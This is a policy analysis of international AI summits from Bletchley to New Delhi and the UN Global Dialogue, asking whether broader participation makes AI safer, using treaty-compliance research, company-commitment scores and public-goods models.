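# Does Broader International Participation in AI Summits Make AI Systems Safer?

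## AI summits and who takes part in them

At the international AI summits, heads of government, ministers and company executives discuss how to develop and govern artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three, and Geneva will host the fifth in June 2027. Participation has grown, with 28 countries and the European Union agreeing to a joint text at Bletchley and 90 countries agreeing to one in New Delhi. In July 2026 the United Nations added its own forum for all 193 member states.

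From the start, the governments at Bletchley resolved to extend their cooperation to more countries. It is less clear whether broader participation makes AI systems safer. A small number of companies and laboratories train the most capable models, and they work in very few places. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. A summit can therefore add dozens of countries without adding any whose laws govern a leading developer.

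### Why governments began to meet in 2023

The idea of a British AI summit predates the current generation of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to a House of Lords committee, which proposed in 2018 that a meeting on the ethical use of AI be held in London by the end of 2019. British legislators were then worried mostly about biased algorithms and data protection, and the committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

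OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened doubts about the British policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. In May 2023 hundreds of experts, including leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The British government set up the AI Safety Institute to test AI models and invited other governments to a summit at Bletchley, but it did not regulate the development of the most advanced models. As Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Bringing those powers together was one of its better options.

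The meeting was about frontier AI. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. Under this definition, a frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier in 2026, even though it is as capable as it was then.

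### What a declaration commits a government to

A summit declaration is a public statement of shared intentions and is not legally binding. Parliaments don't ratify it and courts can't enforce it, but a government that ignores it risks some embarrassment. In contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it.

The verbs in the summit texts suggest how much room governments leave themselves. At Bletchley, governments "resolved" to cooperate and "encouraged" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, while recognising that national approaches may differ. In the New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), the endorsing governments mostly "recognize" or "take note of" initiatives, nearly all of them explicitly voluntary. The term "signatory" is also loose, since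 the Bletchley text ends with a list of countries "represented" at the meeting and the New Delhi text with a list of endorsers.

At summits, companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them. AI companies made a set of these on safety at Seoul. In New Delhi, frontier developers and Indian firms committed to producing evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*.

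Summit declarations still have some value, because the next host can ask participants whether they have kept their promises. According to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the hosts planned to ask participants in the leaders' session how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises, though only "a limited number" would have to answer.

### The meetings and their signatories

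| Meeting | Official theme | Attendance | Signatories | Main output | United States signed? | China signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU; about 100 people | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | "Towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future" (leaders' session) | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU on the first day; ministers from a larger group on the second | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration and annex; Ministerial Statement; company promises on safety | Yes | Not the Declaration |
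| AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI for people and the planet | Over 100 countries; over 1,000 people | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Joint statement; a platform for public-interest AI | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" | About 118 countries; 600,000 recorded participants | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | New Delhi Declaration; company promises on evidence about AI use | Yes | Yes |
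| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | Opportunities; the AI divide; safe and trustworthy AI; human rights and oversight | 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | None recorded | Plenary debate; first report of the UN scientific panel | Took part, at working level | Took part |

Published counts for several of these meetings disagree, mostly because people were counting different things.

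At the Seoul summit, leaders agreed a Declaration and an annex on the first day, and ministers agreed a separate statement on the second. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU for the Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU for the Ministerial Statement. The Declaration's total is lower than Bletchley's 28 countries because the leaders' session was small, not because participation collapsed. The UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) shows that the ten were the G7 countries, South Korea, Singapore and Australia, and that China was not among them.

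There are two official lists for the Paris summit. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French president's office published on the day, has 73. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes 15 organisations, among them the OECD, the European consumer group BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a third figure of 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian list. The Canadian list is the better basis for counting governments.

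The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration kept rising after the summit closed. India's IT minister first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, as the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported, and headlines gave the total as "88 countries". Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs names 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency), for a total of 92.

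Attendance is an even looser measure of participation. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries attended the New Delhi summit, so more than two dozen attended but had not endorsed the declaration by the time of the ministry's list. The gap was wider in Paris, where over 100 countries were represented and 58 were listed as endorsers.

Countries have left the lists as well as joined them. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to the Bletchley text but were absent from the Paris list. Seven countries on the Paris list, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, are missing from New Delhi's. The number of signatories more than doubled between Bletchley and Paris, even without the United States, which has most of the computing power, and the United Kingdom, which started the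 summits.

The United States and Britain had different reasons for refusing to sign the statement in Paris. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, as DW (2025) reported. A British spokesperson quoted by CSIS complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance. Because a government may reject a text for being too vague, a missing signature is poor evidence that the text was demanding. A signature is also weak evidence of agreement on safety. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described as nonbinding.

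The UN Global Dialogue is part of a separate process that began with a General Assembly resolution. According to Tanner and colleagues, it was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In a later Brookings discussion, some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the debate abstract.

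### Three kinds of breadth

"Broader participation" can mean more countries, more developers, or more people from civil society and research. Governments can pass laws and fund testing. Developers decide how to train and release their models, and their conduct is what has to change. Researchers and campaigners have no authority over governments or developers, but they can check claims and object in public.

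A meeting can include many participants of one kind and few of another. In June 2026 France hosted the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, at Évian and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to lunch with the leaders. Few governments took part, but a good share of the leading Western developers did. The Élysée's list for the Paris summit included consumer groups and research institutes. New Delhi's list has 32 more countries than the Canadian list for Paris but no civil society organisations.

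The New Delhi summit is the clearest example of the difference between attending a summit and taking part in its negotiations. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants in New Delhi, against about 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much broader participation was in New Delhi. Bletchley was a closed meeting, whereas the Indian summit was the first in the series to admit people without an invitation, and it ran beside an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. Most of the 600,000 cannot have taken part in negotiations.

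Civil society groups also complained of being excluded. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, criticised the organisers for leaving these groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Nelson also noted that the dates fell on the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She made these points on a panel held in a distant room, in the last slot of the last day. The programme supports the main complaint: chief executives had their own round table with government leaders on 19 February, and the organisers closed the venue to the public that day for the prime minister's visit. However, the critics wanted a larger role for themselves, and the panel's bad time slot may have been an accident.

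Whether a host invites more governments or more groups of other kinds matters, because their priorities differ. Before the UN Dialogue, six months of consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills and infrastructure to use or govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Because the submitters chose to take part, their ranking may not hold for everyone they speak for. Still, inviting more governments would not obviously bring more attention to safety.

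### What "safer" means

Summit hosts discuss safety alongside privacy, fairness, sustainability and many other topics, so we limit the term here to three kinds of harm.

Misuse means that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into a computer network or helping to make a biological weapon. Malfunction means that a system fails at a task people rely on it to perform, as when an AI medical assistant recommends the wrong dose. Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its operators did not intend and they can no longer correct or stop it. A remedy for one of these risks may not help with another. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens makes misuse harder but does not reduce the risk of losing control.

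The governments at Bletchley named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as risks, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not use the word "malfunction", but they acknowledged risks from AI already used in health, transport and justice, where ordinary failures cause harm. The summits do not cover military uses, and a footnote in the Élysée text limits the Paris statement to civil AI, in line with the earlier summits.

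A summit makes AI safer if it makes any of these harms less likely or less severe. Cheaper access to computing power and better training for officials may be excellent reasons to invite more countries, but they don't in themselves make a model less dangerous. A well-trained official may, however, later spot a danger.

### What comes next

The second UN Dialogue, the last that the General Assembly has mandated so far, will meet in New York in May 2027. It will take place alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. The Geneva summit follows on 21 and 22 June, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

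Governments will come to the Geneva summit already aligned with other groups of countries on AI. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. A month later, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

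## How to judge whether a summit made AI safer

To find out whether a summit made AI safer, an evaluator has to trace its effects to developers, because a long list of signatories is evidence only that many governments were willing to endorse a text. This takes four steps: identifying what kind of result the summit produced, estimating what would have happened without it, looking for a documented path from the meeting to a developer's conduct, and assessing separately what the additional participants contributed.

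### Placing results on a ladder

Some summit results come much closer than others to making AI safer. The table ranks them, using the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Rung | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attendance | Governments and developers discuss the risk | List of participants |
| 2. Agreed text | They endorse a statement that developers should test for it | The text and its endorsers |
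| 3. Company policy | A developer publishes a rule that it will test every new model before release | The policy and its date |
| 4. Company practice | Its staff run the tests and hold back a model that fails | Test records, reports by outside testers |
| 5. Behaviour of the deployed system | The released model refuses to help, even when users try to trick it | Independent tests of the released model |
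| 6. Harm avoided | Fewer people make such weapons, or attacks do less damage | Incident data, set against an estimate of what would have happened otherwise |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A developer can publish a testing policy and ignore it when a rival is about to release a better model. It can also test carefully and still miss a dangerous ability. Even if its model refuses every harmful request, the public is still at risk if someone else's open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, will answer those requests.

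The harm a summit prevents is the result that matters, but nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. If a type of catastrophe is rare, there may be no cases with or without a summit. The best available evidence will therefore usually be about what companies do and how their released models behave.

Published claims about the summits tend to cite results lower on the ladder. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Guest, Cass-Beggs and colleagues credit the summits' format with the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' safety promises at Seoul and an international scientific report on AI safety. The Declaration and the promises are agreed texts. The report is not on the ladder until a government or developer acts on it. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* lists the safety institutes that governments founded around the time of Bletchley among the early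 successes. An institute may change company practice by finding a fault before a model's release, but founding one is only a step towards that.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The effect of a summit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The change in harm after a summit doesn't measure this effect, because more capable models can increase harm, and better safeguards that companies find for commercial reasons can reduce it, whether or not the summit was useful.

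A promise made at a summit is effective only if it changes someone's behaviour. Checking whether participants kept their promises shows only compliance, and anyone can comply with a promise to do what they already do.

In the early 1990s, a group of scholars were encouraged by the finding that states mostly comply with treaties, even without the threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have hurt her district's orchestras. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, so the count doesn't show how well they would play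 harder music, such as Mahler's.

Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they tend to avoid ones they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change from what they would have done without it. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers, but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

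They also give a reason to expect shallow agreements where there are no penalties. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. Each would gain for a while by cheating, and as the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain one of more than about 37 per cent. Summit declarations carry no penalties. But the model applies only where a party gains by cheating. A developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, and may keep a promise to do so without any threat of penalties.

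Measuring depth requires a baseline, and Downs and colleagues suggest either the situation at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend. The trend is the better choice for AI because companies were already changing their practices quickly before the first summit. Trends can also mislead, as with the START treaty. It made deep cuts in nuclear weapons compared with what the Soviet Union had been building, but the Soviet Union then ceased to exist, so the buildup might have ended without the treaty.

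Another difficulty is selection, meaning that signatories may behave better than others because of differences that existed before they signed. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so comparing them with the healthy afterwards reveals little about the drug's effect.

Von Stein studied a commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with such restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The Fund encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so much of the compliance came before the commitment. She concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own.

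Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed this. They argued that a treaty can attract willing states and also constrain them later, when breaking it becomes tempting. They added that a government may change its policy because it plans to sign, in which case the earlier change is partly an effect of the treaty. When they compared signatories with similar states that had not signed, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Their objection matters for AI summits because a company might publish a safety policy shortly before a meeting to have something to announce, and an evaluator who counted changes only from the opening day would miss it.

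Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, made a more thorough attempt to estimate what would have happened without a treaty, in this case one that binds 181 countries. They used cigarette consumption figures from 71 countries for 1970 to 2015. They estimated consumption without the treaty first by extending the trend from before 2003, when governments adopted it, and then by predicting consumption from each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry. Cigarette consumption was already falling worldwide, and they found no sign that it fell faster after 2003. They got the same result when they measured from the start of negotiations in 1999, or from the year the treaty became binding in each country.

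*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (2024) reports the opposite, with 24 million fewer young smokers and 2 million more people quitting over a decade across 170 countries. It measures the share of people who smoke rather than cigarettes per adult, and leaves out China. Both findings could be right if fewer people smoke but the remaining smokers have not cut down as much as expected. Evaluators of AI summits have far less data and at least as many possible measures, so they should choose their measure before seeing the results.

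### Tracing the path to a developer

With so few summits to compare, documents are often better evidence than statistics. If a summit changed how a developer tests its systems, the documents should include a request or draft from the organisers, a promise by the company, a new rule in its policy, and records of tests its staff did not run before. The most useful comparison is often between the company's policy before and after the summit. A new requirement that matches the wording of a summit promise is much better evidence than a general statement of support.

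The World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad is a useful precedent because it is voluntary and all 193 member states adopted it in 2010. Rich countries were supposed to stop actively recruiting doctors and nurses from countries with critical shortages. In the first round of reporting, in 2012, only 37 states said they had taken steps to implement it. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* (Tam, Edge and Hoffman, 2016) surveyed officials, recruiters and others in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Respondents reported no significant change in policy as a direct result of the code.

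Their questions would work well for AI. They asked whether colleagues knew about the code and whether respondents could name a specific change it had influenced. If nothing had changed, they asked why. Possible reasons were that it was too soon, existing practice already complied, other pressures had brought about the change earlier, or the recommendations were unworkable. An organiser would respond differently to each. The survey is limited because only 44 of the 393 people listed took part, and they may not have known everything that happened inside their governments.

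Companies' own records can lead an evaluator to count the same action more than once. Anthropic, for example, has a web page that lists what it has done to meet each of its voluntary commitments. It promised the White House that it would assess risks, and made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul summit, so supporters of all three could claim credit for the same assessment.

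A summit may have had influence even if no document shows it. In a review of 224 studies of treaties, researchers found that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. Those that worked did so mainly by changing norms and expectations, and less through long-term legal processes. A conversation between executives and ministers may also change norms and expectations while leaving little on paper. An evaluator can interview the people involved, but should give less weight to accounts from hosts and companies that benefit if the summit is seen as a success.

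### What the additional participants contributed

A summit may have made AI safer for reasons unrelated to its size. Judging the effect of broad participation means comparing the summit with the same summit held with fewer participants. One way to do this is to take a documented path from the meeting to a developer and ask which step would have failed if a particular country or group had not attended.

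A country that joins a summit might bring a developer that would otherwise have promised nothing, or supply testers who speak a language in which a model's safeguards are weak. It might also persuade others to strengthen the agreement's text, which an evaluator could check by comparing drafts, but more participants can also weaken the text. If 28 countries would have agreed to the same text without the other 62, and the same companies would have acted on it, then the other 62 did not make AI safer through the agreement, though they may still have benefited from attending.

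Averages can hide what newcomers do. In the tobacco study, Hoffman and colleagues found that annual consumption was over 1,000 cigarettes per adult lower than predicted in high-income and European countries, but more than 500 higher than predicted in low- and middle-income countries and in Asia. They could not prove that the treaty caused either difference, but an evaluator who looked only at the global average would have missed both.

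### A worked example: promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined them that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run a model without the developer's safeguards. Although the companies didn't make these commitments at a summit, researchers have scored the results in unusual detail.

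The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving 480 company-indicator pairs. Two researchers scored every pair independently, using only public evidence. They agreed on 363 pairs, and the whole team settled the rest. For indicators about a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the headline average was 17 per cent. The detailed scores average 23 per cent. The difference is due to Palantir, which received full marks by default because the researchers did not believe it was a frontier developer. Companies with no audio or image models also got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

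Most of the indicators concern company policy, or practice as the company describes it. One indicator, joining a forum for sharing information, belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder. All 16 companies earned a point for it because they belonged to a US government consortium on AI safety. The researchers found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there, so they gave no further credit. All 16 also reported what their models can do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Companies would advertise their models' abilities even if they had not promised the White House to report them.

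A low score may mean only that a company disclosed little. The company might guard its weights well but withhold details that could help an attacker. A high score is evidence of good disclosure and only indirectly of good practice.

The scores also can't show whether the promises made any difference, because the researchers scored the companies once and had no comparison group. A better design would score signers and similar non-signers both before and after the promises, and then subtract:

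Estimated effect = (change in signers' score) − (change in non-signers' score)

Suppose signers rose from 40 to 53 per cent while non-signers rose from 30 to 38. The estimated effect of signing would be 13 − 8 = 5 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount and that non-signers did not copy the signers. If they did, the estimate would be too low.

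Early signers may already have been more careful. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspected that the first group's practices fitted the promises better. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes safety guidance. One round of scores can't separate the effect of signing early from that of joining the forum or having more money to spend on safety.

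The second group's lower average is not evidence against inviting more companies, either, because a company that rose from 20 to 45 per cent would have changed more than one that stayed at 69 per cent. The researchers would have needed the later signers' scores from before they signed to know what those companies added.

### Common errors

The number of signatures does not show whether a summit made AI safer, but it is easy to mistake for a result because hosts publish it and it usually goes up. More countries joined the New Delhi Declaration after the summit, but developers were not asked to do anything more.

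People also credit summits with trends that were already under way. For example, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will assess and limit severe risks. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that companies had begun publishing these frameworks in September 2023. The Seoul summit cannot have caused those first frameworks, though it may have led other companies to write one, or to do so sooner. The Bletchley summit could have influenced even the first ones, since it was less than two months away when they appeared.

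Finally, four summits are too few to establish a cause. The leaders' declaration at Seoul had far fewer signatories than the Paris statement, but only Seoul had company promises on safety among its main results. The smaller size of the Seoul meeting could explain the difference, but so could the change of host, the change of theme, or the new American administration's open hostility to regulation by the time of Paris. Comparisons within a single summit are more informative, because the host, date and political climate are the same for the companies that signed and those that refused.

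## How many countries an AI safety agreement needs

The number of countries an AI safety agreement needs depends on how their efforts combine. If researchers in one country find a reliable way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, developers everywhere can copy it. But if one developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, other developers' precautions can't undo the release.

The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem for global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to pay for them. An intact ozone layer is one example. Each country is tempted to let others pay, so the world usually gets too little of these goods. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) separates goods that one country can supply alone, goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and goods that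 depend on whoever does least. In *Why cooperate?*, he calls these "single best efforts", "aggregate efforts" and "weakest links". AI safety includes examples of each, so different items on a summit's agenda may need different sets of countries.

### When one country's effort is enough

Barrett's example of a single best effort is the polio vaccine. An American charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research behind both main vaccines, and countries around the world use them. A country will probably pay for such work alone if its benefit exceeds the full cost. If no country gains that much, several have to share the cost, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN. Either way, the group needs only enough members to cover the cost.

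Much research on AI safeguards is similar. For example, some researchers train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. A laboratory that perfected this method and published it would help developers everywhere, including those in countries that had never attended a summit.

However, countries that pay for research tend to study their own problems. Barrett's chapter cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10 per cent of global research funds went to the 90 per cent of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. AI safeguards have a similar gap. According to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Developers in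 California or Beijing may never test for it. Including more countries could therefore improve even this kind of research, because they could supply testers and data.

A safeguard also does nothing until developers adopt it, and one laboratory can't make the others do so.

### When efforts add up

A cut in greenhouse gas emissions does the same good wherever it happens, so only the total matters. Countries make the cheapest cuts without any agreement, but they stop too early because each ignores the benefit to the others. Everyday misuse of AI, such as fraud and routine cyberattacks, adds up in roughly the same way. Each developer's contribution to the total depends on how many people use its models and how well it guards them against misuse, so an agreement does the most good by changing the conduct of the largest developers.

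Nearly all of these are in two countries. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries. The two countries also produced about 88 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, with 59 from institutions in the United States, 35 from those in China and 13 from everyone else.

As an illustration, suppose that each country's share of the risk equals its share of computing power. Then:

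Reduction in total risk = coverage × depth

Coverage is the share of the risk that comes from the agreement's members. Depth here is the fraction by which the agreement cuts that risk.

| Illustrative agreement | Coverage | Depth | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China only | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| All countries, same weak duties | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| All countries except the United States and China | 10% | 50% | 5% |
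| All countries, with stronger duties for the United States and China | 90% and 10% | 50% and 10% | 46% |

The depths are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact values. A universal agreement would have to cut risk by 45 per cent to match the two-country one. An agreement among all countries except the United States and China would cover only 10 per cent of computing power, so it could cut risk by at most 10 per cent, even if its members stopped developing AI altogether. In the last row, the other countries join without weakening the result but add only one percentage point.

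Computing power is a rough proxy for risk. A careless developer with a small cluster may be more dangerous than a careful one with a large cluster, and a company may run clusters outside its home country. The shares could also change quickly, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. Still, the two-country agreement would do better than the weak universal one until the combined share of the United States and China fell from 90 to 20 per cent.

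#### Why small groups find it easier to cooperate

Small groups also find it easier to enforce an agreement. No world government can punish a country that breaks one, so the other members must threaten to do it themselves, and the threat has to be both painful and believable. Barrett imagines the United States and Canada agreeing to clean up the Great Lakes, where each finds it worth cutting pollution only if the other does too. Canada knows that if it cheats, the United States will have good reason to stop cutting pollution as well.

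When an agreement has many members, a threat to stop cooperating if one country leaves is less believable. The others may still gain by continuing, and they would hurt themselves by stopping in protest. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, other countries went ahead without it.

By this reasoning, the United States and China could hold each other to limits on their developers, because each could credibly threaten to lift its own. But each would need a way to detect cheating, and both governments, which lead rival groups of countries on AI, would have to want an agreement.

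In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the related argument that international rules can focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

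Belfield proposes using this bottleneck to reward participation. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulation of frontier AI had passed an international check could import the most advanced chips. Economists call this kind of arrangement a club because its members can keep the benefits from outsiders. Countries therefore can't enjoy the benefits without joining, as they usually can with public goods.

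A chip club would need a few members that have no leading developer of their own. According to the panel, ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia, which makes the chips, each have at least 80 per cent of their markets. Their governments would matter more to this agreement than dozens of others. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. He acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or methods for training a model across many scattered sites, removed that dependence.

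### When one failure is enough

Eradicating a disease requires every country to eliminate it, because an outbreak in one can spread to the rest. Preventing the release of a dangerous open-weight model is a similar problem, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The panel explains that the developer can neither monitor how people use the model nor intervene.

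For a second illustration, suppose that 20 developers could each build such a model, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of releasing one this year. Write *n* for the number of developers and *p* for each one's chance of a release. Each developer avoids a release with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

Chance of at least one dangerous release = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

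| Developers with a 1% chance | Developers with a 0.1% chance | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | about 18% |
| 10 | 10 | about 10.5% |
| 0 | 20 | about 2% |

If ten of the twenty developers cut their own risk tenfold, more than half of the total risk remains. Stricter rules for those ten would hardly help, because even if they never released a dangerous model, the other ten would leave a risk of about 9.6 per cent. The only way to reduce the risk much further is to include more developers.

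That conclusion assumes all the developers are equally risky. Suppose instead that two of the 20 each have a 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model and the other 18 each have a 0.1 per cent chance, which makes the total about 11 per cent. Bringing the two into line with the rest would cut the total to 2 per cent. Persuading the other 18 never to release a dangerous model would still leave almost 10 per cent, so a summit that signed up only those 18 could have near-universal participation and reduce the risk very little.

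The formula also uses the number of developers, not the number of countries. If all 20 developers worked in the United States and China, an agreement between those two governments could cover all of them. A country where nobody can build such a model adds nothing to the risk today, so adding that country to the agreement can't reduce the risk.

Disease eradication is easier in one respect. According to Barrett, once every other country has eliminated a disease such as smallpox, the last one has a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it can then stop vaccinating. The last AI developer may have the opposite incentive. If all its rivals hold back their most capable open-weight models, it could win their users by releasing its own. The others' restraint may therefore not be enough to persuade the last developer, and they may need to offer it something or threaten it.

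### Whether more members mean weaker terms

In the first illustration, the universal agreement was weak by assumption. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whose work on compliance used the story of the school orchestras, later developed a model that gives a reason to expect this weakness. In the model, as Gilligan (2004) presents it in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, countries with different preferences vote on a single policy that will apply to them all.

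Suppose 11 countries are choosing how many weeks of outside testing a model needs before release. The strictest wants 11 weeks, the next wants 10, and so on down to one. If they decide by majority vote, the middle country's choice of six weeks becomes the rule. If the five strictest countries form their own group and vote the same way, their middle country wants nine weeks, so that becomes their rule. If all 11 take part and each has a veto, the rule can be no stricter than the least willing country will accept.

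The tougher rule isn't necessarily better, because it doesn't apply to the six countries left out. A common rule can also let strict countries loosen their own rules. In the group of 11, the country that wanted 11 weeks could drop to six and still comply.

Gilligan argues that the trade-off comes from requiring every country to adopt the same policy. In his own model, countries bargain over a treaty that can set a different policy level for each. In his example, five countries pollute a shared environment. Without a treaty, four of them emit one unit each and the fifth emits two, for a total of six. If all five join, the total falls to about 2.2 units. If the first four sign a treaty without the fifth, it falls only to about 3.5.

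Leaving out the reluctant country also makes most of the others cut their emissions less. The willing members, apart from the one that proposes the treaty, emit 0.11 units each when the reluctant country joins and 0.33 when it doesn't. The reluctant country cuts its own emissions only from 2 to 1.34 units, but that cut benefits the others, so they will accept stricter limits in return.

Gilligan's result depends on a condition that AI summits don't meet. In his model, if any invited country refuses, no treaty takes effect and bargaining continues. The fifth country would prefer to stay out while the others cut their emissions, but its refusal would block the treaty. At the Paris summit, by contrast, the other governments issued their statement without the United States and Britain. Treaty members in Gilligan's model can also punish cheating, but summit declarations carry no penalties.

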